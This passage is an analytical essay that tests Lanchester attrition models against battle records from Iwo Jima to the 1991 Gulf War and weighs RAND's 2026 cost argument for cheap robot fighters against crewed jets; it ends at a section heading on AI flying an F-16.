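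These scores make all the models look more accurate than they are, because they compare troop levels, which change slowly from day to day and whose largest jumps are reinforcements that the modeller enters by hand. Many other pairs of exponents also scored above 0.99, which Stymfal attributes to the missing Japanese figures. Without those figures, the modelled number of defenders can follow any path that starts at 21,500 and ends near zero.

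The estimate of quality is just as uncertain. In Stymfal's best square-law fit, a Japanese soldier is five times as effective as an American one, but in the best linear-law fit, the two are almost equal, because each side lost about 21,000 men. Estimating the defenders' quality from these records requires first assuming how much numbers count.

Iwo Jima was also an unusual battle. The defenders fought to the death and rarely counterattacked, and the fighting was much the same from beginning to end, which suits equations with constant coefficients. But in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that a single square law did not fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The data looked more like three separate battles, each lasting about a week.

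### The Ardennes

The first detailed daily records for both sides came from the Ardennes, where Germany attacked the Allies in December 1944. Bracken combined soldiers and weapons into one total, counting each armoured personnel carrier as 5 soldiers, each tank as 20 and each artillery piece as 40. He then searched for the exponents that best matched ten days of fighting.

He concluded that the linear law fitted in all four versions of his model, but the exponent on numbers ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 across those versions, even though all of them used the same ten days. It depended on whether he counted support troops and whether he allowed for which side was attacking. A weapon that costs ten times as much would have to be 4 times as lethal to justify its price if the exponent is 0.6, and 40 times as lethal if it is 1.6.

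*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) covered the whole campaign, added air sorties and treated all reinforcements as present from the start. Neither the square nor the linear law fitted. According to Stymfal's summary, the best fit had *p* = 0 and *q* = 3, meaning that a side's losses did not depend on the enemy's numbers and rose with the cube of its own. This pattern more likely arose because both sides had the most troops in the field when the fighting was heaviest than because armies become weaker as they grow.

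### Kursk

The records from Kursk, where Germany attacked Soviet forces in July 1943, cover 15 days, draw on archives from both sides, and show which units were fighting each day. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) uses them to compare all combat units with those actually fighting. The Soviets had more than twice as many tanks overall, but the Germans had more among the units that were fighting. A test that counts every unit is therefore wrong about which side had the numerical advantage.

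For the fighting units alone, the linear law had an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. This is the best evidence for any one law at Kursk, but it rests on 14 days of data, after Dinges dropped the quiet first day. The Soviets suffered nearly a fifth of their weighted losses on just one of those 14 days, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka.

The exponent on numbers also depends on the method. When Dinges applied Bracken's search to the fighting units, the exponent was 2.2, higher than in the square law, but a regression on the same data gave −0.1. The regression is probably more trustworthy, because the search restricted lethality to a narrow range and the best fit lay at the edge of that range. The weights for different weapons made much less difference. The linear law fitted slightly better when a tank counted as one soldier than when it counted as 20, so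 these records cannot show what a tank was worth.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, concluded that none of the basic Lanchester laws fits either battle well or consistently fits better than the others. With suitable coefficients, they all give about the same result. Pincombe and colleagues report fit scores of roughly 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk, with all forces counted.

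Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, gave the square law a harder task. They fitted it to the days that had already passed and used it to forecast the next day's losses. They tried this with all the earlier days and with only the last two or three:

| Forecast | R² of the square law |
|---|---|
| Soviet losses at Kursk | −0.93 to −0.10 |
| German losses at Kursk | −9.96 to −0.61 |
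| American losses at Iwo Jima | 0.57 to 0.93 |

At Kursk, every version of the square law did worse than a simple average of daily losses. The comparison is a little unfair because that average is known only after the battle, but a score of −9.96 is still a failure. The model that Liang and colleagues propose did better, scoring 0.24 to 0.37 for Soviet losses and 0.98 or more for German ones. It forecasts each side's strength from that side's own recent strength and does not use the enemy's numbers.

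### The Battle of Britain

Lanchester devised the square law with air combat in mind, where aircraft have no woods or trenches to hide in. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, tested it on daily sorties and losses from 14 August to 30 October 1940. British losses rose as the 1.2 power of German sorties and German losses as the 0.9 power, so doubling German sorties multiplied British losses by about 2.3 and German losses by about 1.9.

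The size of the German effort thus largely determined the losses on both sides, and the Germans did slightly better on days of large-scale fighting. But the ratio of losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of forces, whereas under the square law it would have. Losses per sortie also fell sharply after 15 September, so even this single campaign had two distinct phases.

### Why the fits are fragile

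The equations assume that every unit present is fighting, which is seldom true. Pincombe and colleagues found that from the fourth day at Kursk, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers engaged. Soviet losses, however, closely followed the amount of ammunition multiplied by Soviet numbers (a correlation of 0.89), much as the linear law for area fire would predict. The law may therefore have roughly held when German strength was measured by ammunition fired, but not when it was measured by soldiers engaged. For drones, this suggests counting those launched per day rather than those in the inventory.

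Commanders also choose how many troops to send. If they send more where they expect heavier losses, a side's losses will rise with its own numbers even when enemy fire causes all of them. This may explain why the logarithmic law fits so well. At Kursk, Soviet losses were relatively higher on days when the Soviets had relatively more troops, the opposite of what the square law predicts. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders balance their forces this way, but doubt that it explains the whole pattern.

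Changes between attack, defence and retreat matter more than any of the exponents. Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, divided Kursk into four phases, from the German attack on prepared defences to the German withdrawal. According to Pincombe and colleagues, this raised R² to about 0.8 for all three laws. A model that used only the average loss in each phase also reached about 0.8, so the number of troops engaged added almost no explanatory power once the phase was known.

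Adding more coefficients doesn't solve the problem. In *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019), Das modelled tanks and artillery separately and got an R² of 0.48 with one set of coefficients for the whole battle. Using a new set for each day raised the R² to 1, a perfect fit, but a model with that much freedom can match any record, so it has no predictive value.

MacKay doubts that good tests of the square law will ever be common. The law describes constant, indiscriminate slaughter, and nobody keeps accurate daily records during that kind of fighting. Battles with good records tend instead to be collections of small engagements.

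Comparing many battles avoids the need for daily records. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which MacKay reports, gave *p* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.75, for an exponent of 0.7. By this estimate a weapon at ten times the price need be only five times as lethal. The Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that compiles battle data, compared force ratios with loss ratios across several hundred battles. Lanchester had argued that modern firearms made numbers count for more than they did in hand-to-hand fighting, but the institute found no significant change between the battles of 1600–1900 and those of 1904–1991. (Many soldiers already had muskets in the earlier period, so this is only a partial test of his claim.)

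The fits suggest that numbers usually count for less than the square law implies. They don't show that quality counts for more, because quality in each fit is whatever coefficient makes the curve match the data, rather than something measured independently.

### Wealth, skill and victory in war

Battles last days or weeks, while a war gives a larger state time to use its factories and population. Yet the political scientist Stephen Biddle found in *Military Power* (2004) that the usual measures of material strength, such as population, military spending and the number of soldiers, predicted the winners of wars since 1900 little better than a coin toss. The best measure, gross national product, was right about six times in ten.

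Biddle's explanation is the *modern system*, his term for the methods that armies developed in the First World War to survive modern firepower. Troops disperse, use cover, move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover, and hold reserves behind a deep defence. These methods take long training, and many armies never master them.

Biddle tested the idea that skill can outweigh material on battles where skill and the material balance pointed to opposite outcomes. In March 1918, when the two sides had roughly equal numbers on the Western Front and the weapons of the time favoured the defender, Germany attacked the British and broke through a shallow defence. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, who were deployed in depth, and failed to break through. Biddle chose these cases because rival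 theories had difficulty explaining them, so they show that skill can outweigh material but not how often it does.

Michael Beckley, another political scientist, thinks wealth explains much of what others attribute to skill. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010), he compared performance in twentieth-century battles and found that states with higher income per person fought better. Once he allowed for income, the apparent advantages of democracy, Western culture and education largely disappeared.

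In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley extended this to the strength of whole states. Total output exaggerates the power of populous countries, he argues, because they must spend much of it on feeding, policing and administering their own people. He proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person as a rough measure of what is left over. If *Y* is output and *P* is population,

net resources ≈ *Y* × *Y*/*P* = *Y*²/*P*.

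Beckley measures a state's power by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per person. A state with half its rival's GDP and a tenth of its population would score 2.5 times as high as the rival (0.5 × 5). Beckley found that this measure predicted the winners of wars and disputes better than GDP alone or the standard index of national capabilities, which relies heavily on raw totals. It also fits Britain's nineteenth-century defeats of China, which had the larger economy for much of that century.

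This is the strongest historical evidence that a smaller advanced state can beat a larger one. It is much less useful for deciding whether to buy a few costly weapons or many cheap ones, because rich states have usually had both better weapons and more ammunition per soldier. The formula is also a convenient approximation, and the theory doesn't require output to count exactly twice.

Both men's results probably understate how much material strength would matter if opponents met at random. States tend to avoid wars they expect to lose, so a weak state that fights a strong one often has some hidden advantage, such as an ally, difficult terrain or a greater willingness to suffer.

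### Technology and the size of armies

New technology has favoured larger armies at some times and smaller ones at others. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century because states could now move and feed them. They found little evidence of a lasting jump in mobilisation at the time of the French Revolution, although historians often credit the Revolution and its conscription with creating the mass army.

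Armies shrank in the late twentieth century. The study attributes this to weapons that could deliver explosives accurately from a distance, which made large bodies of troops less useful and more vulnerable. The timing fits, but nuclear weapons and the end of the Cold War also reduced the need for mass armies, and a sample of thirteen states cannot fully separate these causes. The sample also contains only great powers, so it cannot show whether either technology helped small states against large ones.

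Railways favoured numbers more than most weapons have, because they brought more soldiers to the front and kept them supplied. Software that lets one operator direct fifty drones would have a similar effect. Precision weapons reduced the number of soldiers, but a smaller army may fire more munitions, so a reduction in soldiers is not necessarily a return to quality.

### Judging a new force multiplier

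The historical record gives planners no exponent for converting better guidance into an equivalent number of drones. Even a well-measured gain in accuracy would have an uncertain effect on a battle, because at Kursk what each side was trying to do explained its losses as well as any law of attrition did. Chance adds to the uncertainty, and Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, attribute part of the gap between attrition models and recorded battles to weather, misjudgement, equipment failure and luck.

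Biddle argues that deadlier weapons have mostly widened the gap between armies that know how to avoid fire and those that don't, and have made much less difference between two skilled armies. If AI follows this pattern, its most lopsided victories will come against badly trained opponents, and a state that judges the technology by those victories will expect too much of it against a competent opponent.

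AI could break the pattern if software takes over the skills of dispersing, using cover and coordinating attacks. These skills have taken years of training, so they spread slowly and rich states tended to have more of them. A program that did these things for a swarm of drones could be copied in minutes. If a small state's larger opponent obtained the same program, skill would protect the small state less, and the number of drones each side could build would matter more than numbers did in the wars that Biddle and Beckley studied.

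## Three earlier tests: 1945, 1977 and 1991

The armies at Kursk and in the Ardennes had weapons of broadly similar quality, so it is hard to judge from those battles how much a technical lead is worth. In three later cases, one side plainly had better equipment. German jets fought American propeller aircraft in 1945, American pilots flew their newest fighters against cheap ones in mock combat in 1977, and a coalition led by the United States attacked the Iraqi army in 1991. The larger force won in 1945 and the better-equipped one won in 1991, but analysts still argue about the 1977 result.

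### The Me 262 against the Mustang

The Messerschmitt Me 262 was the first jet fighter to enter service. The P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft, escorted the American bombers that the jets attacked. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) compared the two aircraft using the air battles of 18 March and 10 April 1945, when the Germans flew 92 jet sorties against 1,415 by American fighters. They estimated that a jet was about nine times as lethal as a Mustang.

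Under the square law, a force three times as large cancels that ninefold advantage, because 3² is 9. The Americans had 1,415 aircraft against 92 jets, or more than 15 for each jet. Their strength was therefore 1,415², or about 2 million, against 9 × 92², or about 76,000, for the Germans. To draw level, Germany would have needed about 470 jets in the air, or 92 jets that were each 237 times as lethal as a Mustang.

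The square law is also the usual way to calculate a lethality ratio from a battle record. If every aircraft can find a target, a side's lethality is the number of enemy aircraft it destroys divided by the number of its own in the fight. The lethality ratio is then the *exchange ratio* (enemy aircraft destroyed for each one lost) multiplied by the enemy's numerical advantage, here 15.4. A result of 9 therefore means that the Germans shot down about six aircraft for every ten jets they lost. The jets' calculated lethality is far higher than their opponents' only because they faced so many of them.

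Under the linear law, the lethality ratio is the exchange ratio, so the same record would make a jet about 0.6 times as good as a Mustang. As at Iwo Jima, an analyst has to decide how much numbers matter before estimating quality. The Americans win under either law, so only the size of the German lead is in doubt.

The jets were also there to destroy bombers, not Mustangs. More than 1,220 bombers attacked Berlin on 18 March, and Zimmer, in an account for Warfare History Network, describes the jets firing air-to-air rockets in combat for the first time. According to a history quoted by Pumpkin (2025) on a firearms forum, 37 jets shot down 12 bombers and one fighter that day. The source is weak, but if its figures are roughly right, the day's fighting is very little evidence of how a jet fared against a Mustang, because bomber losses don't measure that and only one fighter was shot down.

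Air forces also tend to exaggerate their victories. *Trends in Air to Air Combat* compares actual losses with the claims of American and Russian pilots who fought each other, and finds that the Americans overclaimed by a factor of 2.37 and the Russians by 2.64. If the 1945 figures rest on German claims, and the Germans overclaimed as much as the Americans later did, the true lethality ratio was closer to 4, and a two-to-one advantage in numbers would have offset it.

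By 1945 Germany was short of fuel and experienced pilots, and American fighters attacked the jets near their airfields, where they were slow and vulnerable. Inexperienced pilots made the jet look worse than it was. The ratio of 9 is also based only on sorties flown, so it leaves out jets that were paid for but never flew for lack of fuel. It therefore doesn't measure the aircraft's quality alone, or what Germany got for its money.

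According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the RAND team thinks nine to one is probably about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. Two days of fighting are weak evidence for a general limit, but the figure is useful to compare with later cases.

### Cheap fighters over Nevada

In the mid-1970s the US Air Force was buying the F-15 and the Navy the F-14, both expensive fighters with powerful radars. Most people in the Pentagon agreed that either was better than a Soviet MiG-21, but nobody knew whether it was worth two, three or four of them. Fino (2017), in *The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off*, recounts how the Pentagon ordered the Air Combat Evaluation, or ACEVAL, to find out. It followed the Air Intercept Missile Evaluation, or AIMVAL, which Congress had demanded after objecting to the cost of three separate short-range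 missiles. Both took place in 1977 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Together they involved almost 5,900 sorties and cost $150 million.

The F-5E, a small and simple fighter, played the enemy and carried a simulated heat-seeking missile that represented the Soviet weapons of 1985. Instruments tracked every aircraft, and computers calculated which simulated shots would have hit. The organisers varied the number of aircraft on each side and the starting conditions across ACEVAL's 720 trials.

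One of the analysts summed up the findings as a rule that the more fighters took part, the closer the exchange ratio came to one. Fino paraphrases this as "the larger the fight, the more likely everybody died". Other exercises gave similar results. *Pitfalls in Fighter Force Planning* (Lambeth, 1985) cites a pilot who spent two weeks in mock battles of six F-5s against four to six F-15s. At close quarters the F-15s lost more aircraft than they destroyed. Even when their pilots could shoot without first identifying the target by eye, the F-15s did only slightly better than one for one.

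A pilot can watch only a few opponents at once. Lambeth flew in the back seat of an F-5 in a mock battle over San Clemente Island in August 1980, with some 30 aircraft in a space 20 miles across. At the debriefing, pilots had called about twice as many shots as anybody had seen, so the victims mostly had not noticed the aircraft that scored against them. The F-14s, the largest targets, were among the first eliminated. Coordination was also difficult. Early in ACEVAL, four F-15 pilots needed more than 100 radio calls to divide up their targets.

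The missiles further disadvantaged the side with the more expensive aircraft. An F-15 pilot who fired the medium-range Sparrow had to keep the radar pointed at the target until the missile arrived. In that time the F-5 pilot could fire a heat-seeking missile, which needed no guidance from the aircraft after launch, and both aircraft would be lost.

Lethality is constant in Lanchester's equations, but in these trials the better aircraft's advantage shrank as the fight grew. By Lambeth's figures one F-15 cost as much as three F-5s, so at an exchange ratio of one the F-15 side would lose three times as much money. Shared targeting software might slow the decline in the F-15's advantage, but it would help the F-5s too.

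In the early 1980s a group of Pentagon insiders known as the Reformers used the trials to argue for large fleets of simple aircraft. By their reckoning, the Air Force could buy four F-5s for each F-15 and fly each F-5 more often because it was easier to maintain. Lambeth thought such sums left out much of the cost, and that buying three times as many aircraft wouldn't triple the strength of the force. Extra aircraft need extra pilots, spare parts and parking space, which is limited on the Navy's carriers. A larger air force must also accept weaker pilots.

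The trials had serious flaws as a test of quality. The instruments covered an area only 30 miles across, so the organisers required F-15 and F-14 pilots to identify each target by eye before firing. The rule removed much of the benefit of the long-range radars and missiles that made their aircraft expensive. Lambeth considered it fairly realistic, because pilots could not reliably tell friend from foe at a distance and would usually have had to follow the same rule in a real war. But the Air Force's Tactical Air Command warned against applying the results directly to actual combat.

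A later, unofficial analysis found that numbers and other measurable variables explained only 10 to 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, and that human factors had more than five times the effect of the force ratio. This is compatible with the rule about large fights, because the average exchange ratio can approach one even when the outcome of any particular fight depends on who sees whom first. But the Pentagon could not learn from the trials how many MiGs an F-15 was worth, because that depended on the pilots and the size of the fight.

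The Air Force went on to build a mixed fleet, with cheaper F-16s alongside its F-15s, and the Navy bought F/A-18s to fly with its F-14s. The Air Force had chosen the F-16 in 1975, two years before ACEVAL, so the trials can at most have strengthened the case for a mixed fleet, though some accounts credit them with it. They had a clearer effect on missiles. Having seen what a cheap fighter could do at close quarters, the Air Force decided to keep its expensive ones out of close fights. The services sped up work on AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that lets the pilot turn away soon after firing and attack several targets at once, and put more effort into identifying aircraft electronically at long range.

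### Why the coalition lost so few in 1991

In early 1991 a coalition of 795,000 troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and about four days of ground fighting. The coalition lost 240 people to the enemy. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) calculates that the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was itself a one-sided victory. Every published forecast of coalition losses had been too high, the closest by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

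The coalition had more troops in the theatre than Iraq did, but it won some battles in which it was outnumbered. Those battles are better evidence about quality than the war as a whole.

The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) divides those who explain the result into "technocrats", who credit stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics, and "humanists", who credit training and skill. The technocrats had the early advantage. Rochlin and Demchak describe a rush to praise high technology as soon as the fighting stopped. They also describe critics who replied that most of the war had looked more like a training exercise. Others attribute the result to Iraq's soldiers being too few, too demoralised or too incompetent to resist.

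Biddle checked these explanations against the record of the ground war. Bombing had destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the theatre, but less than 24 percent of those in the Republican Guard, its best troops. At least 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles survived and fought back, but they destroyed only about 40 coalition vehicles. By comparison, 2,250 Arab tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks in 1967.

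Better tanks don't explain the result either. The US Marines mostly used M60A1s from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights and modern armour of the Army's M1A1s, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s almost always lost to a highly practised mock enemy whose vehicles simulated the Soviet T-72, the Republican Guard's main tank.

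Iraqi forces were also not outnumbered in every battle. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Republican Guard brigade of about the same size head-on and destroyed it without a single American death. Biddle argues that Iraqi incompetence alone cannot explain the coalition's low losses, because earlier attackers who were also far more skilled than their opponents, such as the British against the Italians in 1941, lost soldiers at ten or more times the coalition's rate.

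Biddle concluded that technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects. The coalition's weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than similar mistakes in earlier wars, and its troops were skilled enough to exploit them.

### Refighting 73 Easting

On 26 February, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment attacked a larger Republican Guard force in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own 68 to enemy fire.

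The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles made each position visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop American shells. Their outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of air attack, many crews were sheltering away from their tanks, so some tanks were empty when the Americans arrived.

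Researchers surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the participants and reconstructed the battle minute by minute. Biddle then used runs of Janus, an Army combat simulation, in which analysts corrected the Iraqi mistakes or removed American advantages and fought the battle again:

| Iraqi mistakes | Thermal sights | Air supremacy | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the real battle | Yes | Yes | 2 |
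| No warning | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Poor positions | Yes | Yes | About 2 |
| Neither | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions | No | Yes | 39 |
| Both | No | Yes | 16 |
| Both | No | No | 40 |
| Both, but US force strung out | Yes | Yes | More than 25 |

Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could still destroy them by exploiting the other. With both corrected, the Americans lost over 70 percent of their vehicles and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Thermal sights let American gunners see more than 1,600 metres farther than the Iraqis in the sandstorm, but only when a target was exposed. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its commander spots an enemy, so the shooting starts at a range where both sides can see each other.

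If the Iraqi force consisted of the 86 vehicles lost in the first run, the square law gives an American lethality ratio of roughly 28 when the Iraqis made both mistakes and about 1 when they made neither. The American tanks, sights and aircraft were the same in both runs. A technical lead can therefore be worth far more than nine to one against an unskilled enemy, and perhaps very little against a skilled one in prepared positions.

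The run without mistakes overstates Iraqi skill, because Janus gives both sides American standards of gunnery and teamwork unless the analyst specifies otherwise. An army would need much more than better holes and better outposts to match that result. The result also depends on how deep the holes are. When the Army ran its own version with shallower holes, which left the turrets exposed, American losses stayed much closer to those in the runs with a single mistake. Biddle's base case came close to the real battle, with two American vehicles lost instead of one, but a simulation that reproduces one outcome may still be wrong about others.

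Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answers several critics, including Daryl Press, who argued that technology and skill were each sufficient to win. Press cited Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks engaged M1A1s at short range and still lost badly, which he attributed to the American armour. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, he argued, poor Iraqi shooting protected the Americans at least as much as their armour did, because at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits and still destroyed four M1A1s.

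Biddle also objected that Press was explaining why the war was one-sided, when the puzzle was why coalition losses were so much lower than in any earlier one-sided war. But Press's question also matters for choosing between numbers and quality, since a planner wants to know who will win as well as with what losses. Israel's victory in 1967 shows that a country could win decisively without the technology of 1991.

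Two other critics, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, credited the coalition's better awareness of where everyone was. Watts had earlier observed that, between skilled pilots, exchange ratios fall quickly as more aircraft join a fight, however much the aircraft differ. Biddle rejected awareness as a rival explanation, but the two accounts overlap, because thermal sights, sand piles and silent outposts affected who saw whom first.

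### When quality prevailed and when numbers did

Quality prevailed when the better-equipped side could find its enemy and fire before the enemy could shoot back. The Americans could do this at 73 Easting in 1991, partly because of Iraqi mistakes. In the 1977 Nevada tests, the rules and the small size of the test range largely prevented it. In 1945, German jet pilots had to fly through hundreds of escorts to reach the bombers.

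Numbers prevailed when competent opponents met at close quarters in groups too large for anyone to keep track of. They also prevailed when the numerical gap was too wide, as in 1945, when even a ninefold advantage in lethality was far from enough to offset it.

Advantages in skill held up better against larger numbers than advantages in technology did. Lambeth notes that the Israeli air force repeatedly won by huge margins against up to four times as many aircraft of comparable performance. Under the square law, winning at four to one would have required each Israeli aircraft to be more than 16 times as lethal as an enemy one, and most of that difference must have come from the people flying and directing them. This is better evidence that smaller advanced states can beat larger opponents than any of the three main cases. Germany was the smaller power in 1945 and lost despite its better aircraft,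 while in 1991 the coalition had more troops as well as better weapons.

A lead based on equipment may also be short-lived. In 1996 the strategist Colin Gray predicted that the American advantage would fade, because opponents would adapt and much of the technology came from commercial firms (Wirtz 2025, *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*). Wirtz sees today's drones as the next stage of the same technology, now cheap enough for both sides in Ukraine.

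Copying the equipment is easier than copying the training. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that Chinese military documents focused mainly on technical and organisational lessons from 1991 and paid less attention to the coalition's superior training. Today, a line of cheap sensors with software that recognises approaching tanks could give a poorly trained army the warning that Iraq's outposts did not provide. In Biddle's simulation, however, an Iraqi force with good warning but poor positions still lost everything and destroyed only about two American vehicles.

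## Robot fighters against crewed fighters: RAND's 2026 study

The comparison between the Me 262 and the Mustang was one step in a larger argument about AI. Burdette, Heitzenrater and five colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, looked ten to twenty years ahead and assumed that two equally sophisticated opponents both have AI that can think as well as people. They divided war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. For the first contest, they combined Lanchester's square law with estimates of aircraft costs and concluded that AI favours quantity.

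RAND's 2026 study is the most direct on the question so far, though RAND calls it a preliminary assessment. It argues that a robot fighter only has to be good enough, and cheap enough for its owner to buy several, not that it will outfly a crewed fighter.

### Three robots for the price of two-thirds of a jet

Under the square law, *n* cheap aircraft match one costly aircraft when *n*² equals the costly one's lethality ratio, *L*. If the costly one is *c* times the price, then

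cost of matching it = √*L* / *c*.

Burdette and colleagues take the Me 262's 9-to-1 lead in 1945 as roughly the most that quality can achieve against a capable enemy, so *n* is 3, meaning three Mustangs matched one jet. The jet cost about 1.5 times as much as a Mustang, so the side that chose numbers had to spend about twice as much (3/1.5) as the side that chose quality.

For the future, RAND compares the J-20, a crewed Chinese stealth fighter, with a robot similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. It estimates that the J-20 costs 4.71 times as much as the robot. Three robots therefore cost about 0.64 times as much as one J-20 (3/4.71), so the larger force is now also the cheaper one.

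ScienceBlog illustrates the result with 300 superb fighters against 950 simpler drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. If a fighter costs 4.71 times as much as a drone, the drone force would also cost a third less. But ScienceBlog describes the fighters as killing nine aircraft for each one they lose, which is an exchange ratio rather than a lethality ratio. Fighters with that exchange ratio would destroy all 950 drones for about 106 losses. Under the equations, they destroy only about two drones for each fighter lost, because they face so many.

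The RAND example is about how a great power should spend its money, and the saving is of limited help to a smaller state. A state with 64 percent of its opponent's budget could match the opponent's fleet of crewed fighters by buying robots. A state with a quarter of the budget could do so only if each robot cost a twelfth as much as a fighter. If the opponent bought robots too, the state with the larger budget would win again.

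### What the robot will really cost

Burdette and colleagues estimated prices from empty weight, an aircraft's weight without fuel or weapons. Heavier aircraft generally cost more, so this is a reasonable way to price aircraft not yet built in quantity. It is less reliable when electronics are a large part of the price, since a good radar can make a light aircraft expensive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force hoped to pay as little as $1,200 per pound for its robot fighters, about a third of the rate for crewed ones, but this depended on mission equipment also becoming cheaper. A 5,000-pound robot fighter would cost $6 million at the lower rate and $18 million at the higher one.

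The RAND result would not hold with an error that large. If the robot's price rises by more than 57 percent and its performance stays the same, three robots cost more than one J-20.

An actual programme gives a rough check. The Air Force is buying *collaborative combat aircraft*, robots that fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. It originally aimed to pay a third of the price of an F-35 for each one, or about $27 million if an F-35 costs $80 million. At that cost ratio of 3, numbers and quality would tie. The official in charge of the programme has since told reporters that it is "doing much better" than the target, according to the blog Live in the Future.

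Such prices usually leave out development. The same blog reports a request of $1.431 billion for development in fiscal 2027 alone. That one year's bill adds about $9.5 million per aircraft if divided among the 150 or so that the Air Force plans to have by the end of the decade, but $1.4 million if divided among an eventual fleet of 1,000, so the robots are cheap only if the Air Force buys a lot of them.

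Air forces also tend to add features. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* recounts that the Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal 2025, 72 percent fewer than in 1985, because each one costs so much more. Air forces could do the same with robots. War on the Rocks criticises the Air Force for making its first robot wingmen relatively complex, which raises their cost and delays them. The RAND team also warns against loading robots with costly specifications.

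An extra feature isn't always a waste. Suppose better sensors double the robot's price but reduce the crewed fighter's lead from 9 to 4. Two robots would then match one fighter at 0.85 times its cost. Numbers would still be the cheaper option, though the saving would be smaller than before. If the sensors reduced the lead only to 6, matching one fighter with robots would cost slightly more than the fighter itself.

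Robot fighters cost less to keep than crewed ones, a saving that purchase prices don't show. Human pilots must fly regularly to stay competent, and each hour in a fighter costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to UnHerd. At $30,000 an hour, 200 hours a year for twenty years would cost $120 million, more than the aircraft itself. Robots don't need the practice, so an air force could store them for years like missiles and test them occasionally. *Next Generation Combat Aircraft* (2018), from the British defence research institute RUSI, argued that an air force could also build robots in small batches and improve each batch as the threat changed, because it would not need a large fleet just to keep its pilots trained.

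Robots that fight alone are better suited to storage than robot wingmen are, because pilots who will command wingmen in war will have to practise with them, and some of that practice will need real aircraft.

Robot fighters should also be reusable, even if they are cheap enough to lose. An earlier RAND study found that reusable drones were much cheaper than expendable ones if a war required more than a few sorties from each, unless losses would stay high for a long time or recovery would be very expensive.

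### Is nine to one really the limit?

A crewed fighter that costs 4.71 times as much as a robot must be more than 22 times as lethal to be the better purchase under the square law. A ceiling of nine on the lethality ratio rules this out, but that ceiling is based on only two days of fighting in 1945. The American tanks at 73 Easting had a ratio of about 28 against an enemy that made serious mistakes, and about 1 in the simulation where the enemy made none. So a ceiling of nine may well overstate the advantage of quality when both sides are competent, as the RAND team assumes, and be much too low when one side is not.

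The choice of attrition law matters more. Under the linear law, the fighter would need to be only 4.71 times as lethal as a robot. If it were nine times as lethal, matching it would take nine robots, which would cost 1.9 times as much as the fighter. The daily records of the Battle of Britain gave little support to the square law.

But a critic can't keep the figure of nine and switch to the linear law, because under that law the same record implies that the jet was worse than a Mustang. Anyone who uses the linear law to defend the crewed fighter needs better evidence of its superiority than the battles of 1945.

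Extra aircraft also help only if they can join the fight. Davis notes that concentrating forces stops helping once there is no room for more units. The sky has more room than a mountain pass, but 950 aircraft still need runways or launchers, fuel, and a way to avoid firing at the same targets.

Range is probably the weakest part of the comparison. Malandrino and Mahnken (2025) argue that air combat has shifted from dogfights to exchanges of long-range missiles, and that this shift favours larger aircraft that are hard to detect and share information over a network. They suggest that future fighters may look more like bombers. A small robot fighter has less room for fuel, a powerful radar and large missiles.

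A fighter carrying four long-range missiles, each with a three-in-four chance of hitting, would on average destroy three robots before they could shoot, so the three-for-one rule would fail. But the fighter would then have no missiles left. Four robots would together cost only 0.85 times as much as the fighter, and the survivor could chase it home or attack the tanker aircraft that refuels it. Longer range is therefore much less decisive when the fighter has to fly hundreds of miles for more missiles than when it can keep reloading.

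### AI at the controls of an F-16

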